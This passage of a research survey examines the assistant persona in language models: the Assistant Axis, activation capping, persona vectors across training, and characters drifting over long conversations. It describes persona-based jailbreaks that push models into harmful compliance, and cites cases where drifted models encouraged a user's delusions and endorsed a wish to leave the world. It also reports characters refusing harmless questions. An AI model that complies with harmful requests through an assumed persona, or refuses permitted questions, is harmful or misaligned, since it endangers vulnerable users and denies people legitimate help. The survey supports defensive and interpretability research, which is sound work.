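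Overconfidence accounts for much of the difference. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its loss, the average negative log-probability of the person's actual answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, this is equivalent to giving that answer a probability of 22% before instruction tuning and less than 2% afterwards. The tuned model's top choice was right almost as often as before, but the model gave far too little probability to the other answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create strong expectations that examples in the prompt don't easily override, or that it may optimize too hard for tasks with a single right answer, but they did not test these explanations.

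Their alternative, also called Spectrum Tuning, starts from the base model. Each training sequence contains a description of a task and several outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's opinions or numbers drawn from one distribution. The model learns to predict each output. It has only the description when predicting the first, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. It can then use earlier outputs to narrow its predictions of later ones. Training leaves out the description in about a fifth of the sequences, and makes only one pass through the data, which helps keep the model's probabilities realistic.

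On tasks from new sources, models trained with Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Their accuracy was about the same in 10 of the 15, better in 3 and worse in 2. On free-text tasks, they usually only matched the base models. Further training can therefore leave steerability intact. But Spectrum Tuning replaces the usual chat roles with a description, an input and an output, so it doesn't produce an ordinary assistant or show that a model can have both a strong assistant persona and the base model's steerability. Recognition tuning comes closer to showing that, because it began with a collapsed default and kept most of it.

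### Comfort and challenge in advice

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied the stance an adviser takes toward the person asking, which is closer to a persona. They sorted replies by whether they comfort or challenge, and by whether they help people think and decide for themselves. A "Healer" comforts constructively, a "Stoic" challenges constructively, and a "Technician" gives neutral practical help. "Enablers" and "Doomers" are mostly the unconstructive versions of comfort and challenge.

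One study compared the top-rated human replies to 1,280 personal situations from Reddit with advice from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A language model judge classed 46% of the human replies as the "Healer" persona, against 91 to 99.8% of the models' replies. The figures differed with two other judges, but the models still relied on this persona far more than people did.

To see where the habit came from, Kumar and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 checkpoints on a larger set of situations. By the same judge's count, the Healer share was 27% in the base model, 70% after SFT, 78% after DPO and 74% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. All three judges found a large rise over post-training and a slight fall in the last stage. This agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that most of the narrowing in these models did not happen during reinforcement learning.

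Only one of the three judges found a collapse, with a narrower range of personas after post-training than in the base model. The other two classed 65 to 72% of the base model's replies as Enabler, so by their count post-training replaced one dominant persona with a more even mix. The base model also received its prompts in a different format, which could explain some of the change.

These figures describe default behavior, but Kumar and colleagues also tested whether prompting could change it. They took 29 situations in which the human reply was Stoic and had the finished Olmo model reply to each one repeatedly. Without guidance, the model gave at least one Stoic reply in six attempts for 15% of the situations. When the prompt described how challenging and how constructive the reply should be, this rose to 32%, and to 59% with 64 attempts. The model could evidently challenge people constructively,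 but it seldom did so even when told to. They did not run this test on the base model, so post-training may not be the cause.

They next trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it replied, to distinguish situations that called for comfort, challenge or practical help. The classifier found 75% of the situations that called for challenge, but the model's own replies offered constructive challenge in only 5% of them. This looks more like a failure to use an ability than a lack of one. However, the classifier's overall accuracy was 65%, and one that used only the representations of the input words reached 60%. Much of the information may therefore come from the wording of the posts, and the model may not use it when selecting a stance.

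Training the model to imitate human replies restored a human range of personas but made the advice worse. When the human reply was Stoic, 57 to 68% of the imitations were Doomer. Human raters preferred the original model's advice about three-quarters of the time.

A more successful method had the model write replies guided by the human ones, then used SFT to train it on those closest to the human replies in stance. This raised the share of constructive challenge to 39.5% in situations that called for it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the quality of the advice then raised it to 51%, although the reward model had no access to the human replies. Raters expected the final model to help people more in the long term than the original in 56% of comparisons, but they also judged its advice slightly more harmful. The additional optimization made an uncommon stance easier to call up, as the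 formula predicts when the reward favours the captain.

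## Is the assistant a fixed place inside the model?

The default assistant persona corresponds to a recognizable region of a model's internal activity, near one edge of the range of characters the model can play. It is less clear that anything holds the model there. An ordinary conversation can move the model steadily out of this region or bring it back, depending largely on what the user writes.

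### Finding the Assistant Axis

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Lu and colleagues treated these lists as points in a space with thousands of dimensions and looked for the assistant's position in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used a separate language model to help list 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and write five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model gave 1,200 replies per role, one for each pairing of prompt and question. A language model judge sorted the replies by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it.

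The team computed a role vector for each role by averaging the activations at a middle layer over every token of the replies in which the model played that role. Full and partial performances had separate vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463. Since the model answered the same questions in every role, differences between the vectors should mostly reflect character rather than topic.

The team then ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions on this component had a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models.

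To locate the default, Lu and colleagues asked the same questions with no system prompt, or with a plain one such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged those activations too. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the default lay only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine of the top ten components. The first component came from the role vectors alone, so the method did not force the default to its edge.

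The Assistant Axis is computed more simply, by subtracting the average of the fully played role vectors from the default's average activation. It points in much the same direction as the first component. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

### How much existed before post-training

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the public base model of Gemma 2 27B. Its top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruction-tuned version. However, the base model only processed replies that the tuned model had written. The result shows that the base model already distinguished these characters in nearly the same way when processing existing text, but not whether it would have written them the same way.

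In a second experiment, the team took the axis from tuned models and added it to the activations of base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer religious or spiritual callings. The assistant seems to have come from helpful human characters in the training text, with the idea of being an AI attached later. This agrees with the persona selection model and makes it plausible that reward training moves a model along an existing direction.

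### Pushing a model along the axis

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Lu and colleagues assigned the tuned models one of 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, then steered them away from the assistant and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, the models often took on the role while still identifying as an AI. Qwen, told to be a debugger, gave its name as Qwen. With moderate steering, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

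When pushed harder along the axis, Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they had, instead of becoming better at a role such as debugger. Qwen did something similar at the extreme. The far end of the axis is an average of hundreds of characters, so moving toward it weakens the assistant without selecting any particular character. A user who wants a gruff ship's captain needs the model to take on that character as well as move away from the assistant.

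Steering in the other direction made models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character willing to help with something harmful. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

### Which conversations move the model

To see what happens without steering, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt, so each conversation began with the default assistant persona. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas for each pairing of models.

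The models stayed within the assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved far toward the other end of the axis when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. All three models did this, whichever model played the user. This is the evidence for the paper's conclusion that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant.

The same model can move in both directions because each user message makes some speakers more likely than others. A request for a checklist makes a step-by-step answer from an assistant more likely, because people ask assistants for that kind of thing. A demand to know what it feels like when the tokens run out makes a different speaker more likely. Training sets only the odds at the start of the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicted much of the variation in where the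 next reply fell on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10).

They take this to mean that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. That may be right, but the regressions used only the message as a predictor. In a conversation that stays on one subject, the latest message also gives information about the earlier ones, so a model with a lasting internal state could produce the same figures.

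Another of their experiments suggests that history does matter. Qwen first answered an innocuous question in an assigned role, then received a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the assistant, the more often it tended to comply with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role prompt was still in the conversation, though, so it could still have been influencing the model.

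Users also ask for some of the movement. Requests to write in a particular author's voice lowered the model's position on the axis, and a model that could not move in response would write poorly. How much of the movement in the distressed conversations was a change of character is harder to determine. The role vectors came from a common set of questions, but conversations about trauma and code also differ in vocabulary and tone, which could account for some of the movement. A fair comparison would need replies to the same distressed messages from a model that was demonstrably still the assistant.

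The transcripts are clearer evidence that something went wrong. In one, Qwen began with careful answers about whether it was conscious and ended by encouraging the user's delusions. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind.

### What would make the assistant an attractor

An attractor has to draw conversations in from many starting points and draw them back after a disturbance. Suppose the distance from the assistant follows a simple rule:

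next distance = (1 − k) × current distance + push from the user's message

Here k is the share of the distance that the model recovers in each turn when nothing pushes it. If k is 0, the model stays wherever the last push left it. If k is 0.3, about 17% of a disturbance remains after five turns without a push.

A user who keeps pushing can hold the model away from the assistant even if the pull back is real. With a constant push of 1 unit per turn and k at 0.3, the distance levels off at 1/0.3, or about 3.3 units. The simulated users in distress kept confiding in the model until the end, so those conversations show that the push was stronger than the pull near the assistant, but not that the pull was absent. To measure k, an experimenter would have to stop the push and track how quickly the model returns to the assistant, if it does.

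Lu and colleagues came closest to this in a single conversation with Qwen. The opening message gave it the role of an information broker who dealt in insider trading, and its position started far from the assistant. Questions about the character's background kept it away, but several requests for ordinary explanations brought it back into the assistant's range. It had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues call this evidence of an "Assistant attractor".

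Unlike the other conversations, this one shows the model starting outside the assistant persona and returning to it. But requests for explanations also produced assistant-like replies in the main experiment, so they may simply have pushed the model toward the assistant, as the questions about its background pushed it away. A convincing test would use follow-up messages that suit the broker and the assistant equally well, start from many different characters, and compare each conversation with one that received the same follow-ups without the original disturbance.

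Three other studies test parts of the idea, but none tests it for the assistant persona. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses an equation similar to the one above to model how far a model's replies diverge from a reference over a conversation. The divergence fluctuated around a limited level instead of growing indefinitely. This is compatible with a restoring force, but the divergence would also stay limited if each reply depended only on the latest message and the messages themselves varied within limits.

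In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activations in the middle of a reply to steer them toward irrelevant topics. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, remarked that something was wrong and returned to the question while the steering was still active. It did so explicitly in only 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less. When the team switched off 26 internal features they had linked to staying on topic, the rate of repeated attempts fell by a quarter. Models can therefore have some internal machinery for returning to the topic after a disturbance, but nobody knows whether anything comparable returns them to the assistant persona.

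In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns without a human user. They tracked the text with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The debates began in a shared region and moved apart, toward endpoints typical of each model. Selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with different random seeds, and the pattern also appeared when both copies were neutral participants instead of opponents.

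Their numerical test of separation is less persuasive than the movement over time and the repeated runs. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and treat any result above 1 as evidence of distinct regions. But that distance includes the spread of both sets of endpoints, so two identical clusters would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

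Ko and Geiping also paired different models, and each model's endpoint shifted toward its partner's, though by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku had a strong effect on its partners' endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano's own endpoint shifted easily. The partner's influence lasts for the whole debate, so this experiment again can't show whether a model would return once that influence stopped. The endpoints also differ between models, and text embeddings cannot establish whether any of them is the default assistant persona.

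### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues also built an artificial restoring force, which they call activation capping. At each token it measures how far the activations extend along the Assistant Axis and raises the value to a minimum if it has fallen below:

h ← h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2v to h when the position is 3 and leaves h unchanged when the position is 7.

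Applying this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 worked best, with the minimum set at about the default assistant's own average. Harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional understanding. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its own summary. When the team replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusions, and Llama recognized the user's distress.

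The replays used the same user messages, so they are good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour and isn't just a by-product of the topic. They also suggest that whatever natural pull these models have toward the assistant was too weak in those conversations. But none of the capability tests measured whether a capped model could still play a harmless character well. Under capping, Qwen still accepted the broker role and steered the requests toward legal alternatives. That caution is desirable in such a broker, but it would be less welcome in every sentence from a harmless character, such as a ship's captain.

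### Persona vectors across training

The axis compares a finished assistant with other roles. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) examines when such directions form by following four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of Olmo 3 7B. For each trait, the researchers had the model write text that expressed it and text that expressed its opposite. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of text is the trait's persona vector. They tested each vector by steering the model with it and having a judge score how much the trait increased, on a scale from 0 to 100.

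Three of the four vectors worked after 0.22% of pretraining, the earliest point at which the model wrote coherently enough for the method. The humour vector took longer to work and remained weak. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that vectors from the base model still steer the fully post-trained model, and conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses personas that pretraining has already set.

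The earliest vectors have very little effect. The evil vector from 13 billion tokens into pretraining raised the finished model's score by 0.09 points, compared with 11.3 for the vector from the end of pretraining. For impoliteness, no vector from before about 3 trillion tokens had a statistically reliable effect. The directions also kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. The claim that post-training inherits these directions is well supported for the late base model, but much less so for the first fraction of a percent of pretraining.

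The table gives the increase in each trait when the researchers extracted a vector from a model and steered that same model with it.

| Trait | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 16 | 32 | 17 | 19 |
| Sycophantic | 16 | 42 | 26 | 20 |
| Impolite | 38 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Humorous | 5 | 23 | 11 | 9 |

SFT nearly eliminated the steering effect for impoliteness, plausibly because its example replies are polite. The other three traits became easier to steer, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute partly to easier extraction from a model that follows instructions. DPO then weakened the effect for those three traits and partly restored it for impoliteness. Reinforcement learning, which used no KL penalty in Olmo 3, changed each figure by 6 points or less. Most of the change came before reinforcement learning, as did most of the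 loss of variety in these models.

The sycophancy figure fell from 36 to 16 between the last two base checkpoints, which were only about 50 billion tokens apart in a run of some 6 trillion. Even a 15-point difference between SFT and DPO could therefore be partly noise.

Apertus 8B, another open model, gave similar results from its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Its post-trained version was generally easier to steer than Olmo's, except toward evil, where most base-model vectors had little effect. There was only one post-trained version to test, so the changes can't be traced to particular stages of post-training.

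A trait is also simpler than a character. Impoliteness may be one of the captain's traits, but it doesn't make up the whole character, so these four vectors don't show where the assistant is inside the model.

### How to measure the effect of β

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the penalty weight β, so their results cannot show whether a weaker penalty ties a model more closely to the assistant. One could test this by applying their combined methods to checkpoints from RLHF runs that start from the same SFT model and differ only in β. Each value of β would need several runs because neighbouring checkpoints can differ substantially.

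The simplest quantity to track is the default persona's position on the Assistant Axis. The axis should be extracted once, from the shared SFT model. If it were extracted again from each checkpoint, a change in position could reflect a change in the axis as well as in the persona. Every checkpoint should also be run on the same fixed set of replies, as Gemma's base model was. If the activations on that text change between checkpoints, training has changed how the model represents the characters, not just which words it produces.

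Measuring only the default's position could miss the effect of β, because the default is already near the edge before β changes, and in the DPO experiments of Dierking and colleagues, models with almost identical defaults differed greatly in steerability. A more informative measure is the smallest push away from the assistant at which the model fully plays an assigned role in half of its replies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues express the size of a push as a fraction of the model's typical activation size, which makes it comparable between checkpoints. They also checked that pushes of equal size in random directions had little effect, and the same control would be needed here. The judge would have to score the assigned role specifically, since a model that lapses into mystical prose has left the assistant persona without taking on that role.

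By the formula for the optimum, if the reward gap is 0.1 in the assistant's favour, as before, training shifts the log odds by 1 at β = 0.1 and by 5 at β = 0.02. If a push of 10% of the typical activation size shifts them back by 2, the model with the weaker penalty should need an extra push of 20% of that size. If the reward instead favours staying in character, the model with the weaker penalty should need a smaller push than the other model. If the push needed doesn't change with β in either case, that would count against the idea that the penalty controls the pull toward the assistant.

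The role vectors could also show whether training has changed the captain himself. If it has, his vector would move closer to the assistant's as β falls.

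## Do assigned characters slide back to the assistant in long conversations?

In a long conversation, a model that has been assigned a character usually drifts part of the way back toward the replies it gives with no character assigned. The speed depends on the model and on what the user talks about. The cause is less certain, because a trained pull toward the assistant, the weakening effect of the instruction that assigned the character, and the model's own earlier replies could each produce the same drift.

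### Characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini families. Their eight characters included Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. The system prompt described the character and told the model never to reveal that it was an AI, and it stayed in place throughout the conversation.

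The team used two kinds of conversation. In persona-directed dialogues, an interviewer asked the character about childhood, fears and favourite books. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user sent requests that real people had made to language models, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The team cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to after the last, and asked the model the same test questions at each point.

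The character's knowledge, style and consistency all declined. In goal-oriented dialogues the drop was statistically significant by round 7 and never reversed, while in interviews it became significant only in the final rounds. On personality questions, the models' answers moved away from the character's known traits and toward the answers the same model gives with no assigned character.

Playing a character also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests at first, but their refusal rate rose toward the plain model's as the conversation went on. Gemma 3 27B answered a question about how to kill someone painfully in Lestat's voice when asked before any conversation, but refused outright after 102 rounds.

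Refusals of harmless questions don't fit this pattern. The characters refused these questions more often than the plain model from the start, and their refusals became even more frequent in interviews. Some refusals were in character, as when Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, wouldn't give out Minnie Mouse's home address, saying that Juno was nobody's personal assistant. A rising refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the model has slid back to the assistant persona.

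The wording of the replies is better evidence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for word combinations that distinguished a character's replies from the plain model's, such as "Gaston" with "fights" for the character and "As an AI" for the plain model. Over the dialogues, the character's combinations became rarer and the plain model's became more common, so the characters came to sound more like the plain model rather than just vaguer.

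By the last round, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%. More than half remained, even though the conversation was longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT logs. Larger models stayed in character better, but their consistency still declined. In goal-oriented dialogues, the plain model also got worse on some tests of instruction-following, which explains part of the convergence in those scores.

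Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found a similar slide with styles instead of characters. They sent three models the same 100 scripts of 100 user messages, with and without an instruction to be sarcastic or to be cold and impersonal. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 7 on qualities such as harm and empathy. The table gives the average gap between the styled replies and the same model's default replies to the same messages.

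| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

When told to be sarcastic, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini lost about 60% of their distance from the default, while Gemini lost only 4%. When told to be cold, all three lost between 15% and 28%. Both styles faded faster in conversations about money, medicine and mental health than in ones about entertainment.

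The software used a sliding window for long conversations, so the models' earliest and most strongly styled replies may have dropped out of the context. This could have caused some of the decline. But Gemini stayed sarcastic under the same procedure, so the window alone was not enough to make a style fade.

### When the instruction goes missing

In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, David Fraile Navarro studied a more abrupt change. In February 2026, a user sent an ordinary greeting on Discord to their AI agent, Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent replied by referring to Paul as somebody else and claimed that it could not send messages on Discord.

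With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, Fraile Navarro saw no failures in 46 tests, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation. He had first suspected that repeated automated exchanges, in which a timer prompted the agent to check for tasks, had gradually weakened the persona.

The cause was a software fault. The harness, the program that runs the model as an agent, sent the persona only when it started a session. When it resumed the session, it sent the conversation history and its own standard system prompt. In one logged example, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 while all 21 earlier messages remained.

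Fraile Navarro then deliberately reproduced the fault. Each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 automated checks before the human greeted the agent. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognize the channel, or sent the user the acknowledgement code meant for the timer.

| Automated checks before the greeting | Failures with the persona on every turn | Failures with the persona on the first turn only |
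|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 0 of 20 | 37 of 40 |

More repeated turns did not raise the failure rate. In the right-hand column, the rate could not have risen because every session had already failed after one check. The middle column is more informative, because the persona held as well after fifteen checks as after one.

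The persona did not always disappear without the instruction, either. None of 20 sessions failed when the first turn without the instruction came after a conversation with a person that was full of material about Paul. The two kinds of exchange differed in both content and speaker, so it isn't clear whether the human mattered or just the material about Paul. Putting the persona back in the system prompt restored it in 10 of 10 sessions.

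The failure could also be invisible. In the original incident, the agent began to chat normally again after the user told it that its messages were arriving on Discord. The same correction worked in only 13 of 37 failed sessions, and even then the agent usually did not speak as Paul. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the instruction. He devised the coding scheme for these figures after his coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both Paul and Claude, but the original scheme gave similar results, 0 of 18 compared with 15 of 17.

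In another test, the greeting didn't mention Paul's name. All ten agents without the instruction seemed normal but said they were Claude when asked. The same change could have gone unnoticed in some of the 20 sessions that followed a rich human conversation, because Fraile Navarro didn't ask agents about their identity until a later experiment.

He interprets these results as a return to the model's trained default. But the harness's own prompt was still in place, so the agents may have been following its instructions. One could test this by changing that prompt to assign a third identity, such as a filing clerk named Otto. If the agents then called themselves Otto, the prompt would explain the change, but if they called themselves Claude, the trained default would be the better explanation. The experiments also cover only one model and mainly one harness, so the failure rates may not apply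 to others.

### Why a character might fade

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a formula that helps to separate the possible causes. It treats a model's persona as a belief, with log odds that are the sum of two terms:

log odds of the character = prior log odds + evidence from the context

The prior comes from training. The evidence includes the instruction, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies.

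A trained pull toward the assistant lowers the first term. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) gives some evidence that training determines which role a model falls back on. Assistant models told to play the human side of a conversation returned to the assistant's role in 20 to 60% of conversations. Models trained to write the human side kept to it 91 to 98% of the time.

However, the prior is the same at turn 100 as at turn 1, so it can explain where a character slides to but not why the slide takes time. To explain that, either something in the context must change, or training must also have given the model an active tendency to return to the assistant at each turn. Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time, so its objective gives no direct reason to expect such a tendency.

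A second possibility is that the instruction loses influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested that models pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation grows. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also think the accumulating dialogue may dilute the character's description. But their goal-oriented dialogues did more damage than interviews of the same length, so length can't be the whole explanation.

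The third explanation is that the model's own replies, which stay in the context, act as evidence about who is speaking. An itinerary for Lyon is more typical of an assistant than of a vampire, even if it opens with "My dear mortal", and after ten such replies the speaker looks much like an assistant. This would explain why practical requests weaken a character faster, and why a conversation full of material about Paul could preserve him. But by the same logic an interview should strengthen a character, since nearly every answer is about him, and in the experiments interviews only slowed the decline. A fading instruction combined with assistant-like replies fits these results better than either alone.

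### What a weaker penalty would do

These explanations make different predictions about the penalty weight β. In the ship's captain example, the starting odds are 99 to 1 in his favour and the reward is 0.1 higher for the assistant's replies. His log odds on the first turn are 4.6 before reward training, 3.6 after training at β = 0.1, 2.6 at β = 0.05 and −0.4 at β = 0.02.

Suppose the instruction loses 0.1 nats of its effect each turn. The captain and the assistant then become equally likely at turn 36 for β = 0.1 and at turn 26 for β = 0.05, while at β = 0.02 the assistant is more likely from the start. A weaker penalty makes the slide visible sooner, but the log odds change at the same rate in all three models.

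If the model infers which character it is playing from its own replies, the effect compounds over the conversation. At β = 0.1, the model first answers as the captain 97% of the time, and most of its replies make the captain more likely on the next turn. At β = 0.02, it first answers as the captain 40% of the time, so most first replies make him less likely. Across repeated runs from the same prompt, some should settle on the captain and others on the assistant, and a modest change in β could reverse which outcome is more common.

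An active, trained tendency to return to the assistant persona would change how fast the character slides back. If reward training creates that tendency, a weaker KL penalty should make the lines steeper, even when an experimenter repeats the instruction before every question.

All of these effects reverse if the reward favours staying in character. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, models trained with PPO to be consistent kept their personas equally well or better as dialogues grew from 10 to 60 utterances.

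A researcher could separate the explanations further by editing transcripts at turn 60. One version would repeat the captain instruction just before the next question, and another would replace the model's own replies with gruffer ones. If repeating the instruction restores the captain, the instruction had lost influence, and if the gruffer replies restore him, the model's original replies had been weakening the character. Any shortfall that remains after both edits would be the best measure of a trained pull, and comparing it across values of β would test whether the KL penalty affects that pull.

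No published study appears to have varied β, or the length of RLHF, and then measured reversion over the turns of a conversation. *Objective Matters* (2026) varies the training, but it uses "persona drift" to mean change caused by training, not change during a conversation. It compares ways of fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks and tests the resulting models for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. With most methods, clear changes appeared only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training. With a KL penalty, there was virtually no change at any training length, as one would expect if the penalty keeps a model's character in place. But ORPO, a preference method with no reference model, gave the same result, so a KL penalty isn't the only way to get it.

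*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) tests how post-training stages and conversation length affect role-play, but on different models. In Olmo 3, immoral characters scored 4.5 points below moral ones after SFT, 7.6 below after DPO and 6.5 below after reinforcement learning. DPO widened the gap mostly by making the immoral characters less faithful, so preference training can weaken some characters much more than others. The paper varies role-play length from 6 to 24 turns on Qwen and DeepSeek models, so it can't show whether the Olmo training stages change how quickly a character fades.

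### When models talk to each other

Long conversations can also move a model away from the assistant persona, as Lu and colleagues found with conversations about therapy and AI consciousness. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from 10 organizations and reports that many of them drifted from the default assistant persona during long coding sessions, though a single reminder largely restored it. Conversations between two models can end even further from that persona.

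In informal experiments from 2026, two copies of a model each received the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and exchanged messages for 30 turns. Each model tended to finish in roughly the same way from five different openings. Copies of GPT-5.2 kept designing systems and procedures. When the opening asked them to discuss climbing, they began normally, then spent their last turns passing the same sentence about gym grades back and forth. When the system prompt banned frameworks, version numbers and decision trees, they chatted about busy lives for a while, but by turn 22 they had built a branching decision procedure anyway. (With the ban and the climbing topic together, they did stay on climbing, although they analysed each fall like an engineering fault.)

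This fits the definition of an attractor fairly well, because the conversations reached a similar state from several starting points and despite attempts to prevent it. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic (2025), which similarly found that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

In the debates Ko and Geiping ran, where a conversation ended up depended on the model rather than the topic. A judge model scored the traits of each side's replies. Copies of Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself nearly three times as much as copies of the next-highest model, Nemotron's copies agreed with each other emphatically, and Grok's copies agreed least and rebutted most.

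In debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutrality whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. This resembles a return to the default assistant persona, but their opponents' arguments could also have caused the shifts.

Some of these traits may belong to each model's own version of the assistant. But the assistant persona is built around helping someone, and in these conversations nobody needs help. Each copy responds to the other's habits instead of a person's request. Ko and Geiping mention an explanation by Alexander (2025), in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies, so the bias grows with every turn.

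The earlier rule for distance from the assistant shows how this could happen even if the assistant has a real pull. A person who sends neutral messages gives no push, so the model recovers a share k of its distance each turn and returns to the assistant. A copy gives a push in proportion to its own distance. If that proportion is a, and both copies are equally far away, then

next distance = (1 − k + a) × current distance

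With k at 0.3 and a at 0.2, the distance shrinks by 10% each turn. With a at 0.4, it grows by 10% each turn and is nearly seven times as large after 20 turns. The same model could therefore move back toward the assistant persona when talking to a person but away from it when talking to a copy of itself. The growth has to stop somewhere, and that point is an attractor for the pair, though neither model might return to it when talking to a person.

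Another suggestion is that these exchanges are so unlike the training conversations that the models fall back toward base-model behaviour. The same informal experiments tested this on checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, with five runs for each. Late in SFT, every run ended with the two copies repeating the same text word for word. After DPO, the copies wrote programming tutorials and fantasy stories with plots that moved forward. Early in reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of the five runs ended in a few meditative phrases about listening and waiting. The released models' conversations ended in different ways.

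Verbatim repetition is a common failure of base models, which gives the suggestion some support. But many of the repeated passages in the SFT runs were offers of assistance, which are much more likely to come from post-training than from the base model. The changes in repetition across training stages also count against the suggestion. Repetition was worst after SFT, nearly disappeared after DPO and partly returned late in reinforcement learning, so it did not simply decrease as training moved the model further from the base model.

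These runs are close to the missing experiment because they compared long conversations after different lengths of reinforcement learning. However, neither copy was playing an assigned character, and much of the reward in Olmo's reinforcement learning came from checking answers rather than from human preferences.

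## Can training keep a default without losing other characters?

A model can keep a strong default and still play other characters, especially if its training rewards it for playing them. Recognition tuning showed that steerability can return while the default mostly stays in place, and reinforcement learning has made models markedly better at staying in an assigned character when rewarded for doing so. Strengthening the KL penalty is less selective because it limits every change that training makes, and it cannot restore characters that the reference model has already lost.

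### Raising β

If a weak penalty causes models to lose characters, a larger β should help them keep more of them. Dierking and colleagues found that it did in their DPO experiments, but in their RLHF experiments the strongest penalties did not keep written answers more steerable. The evidence for increasing β is therefore as mixed as the evidence that a weak penalty causes models to lose characters.

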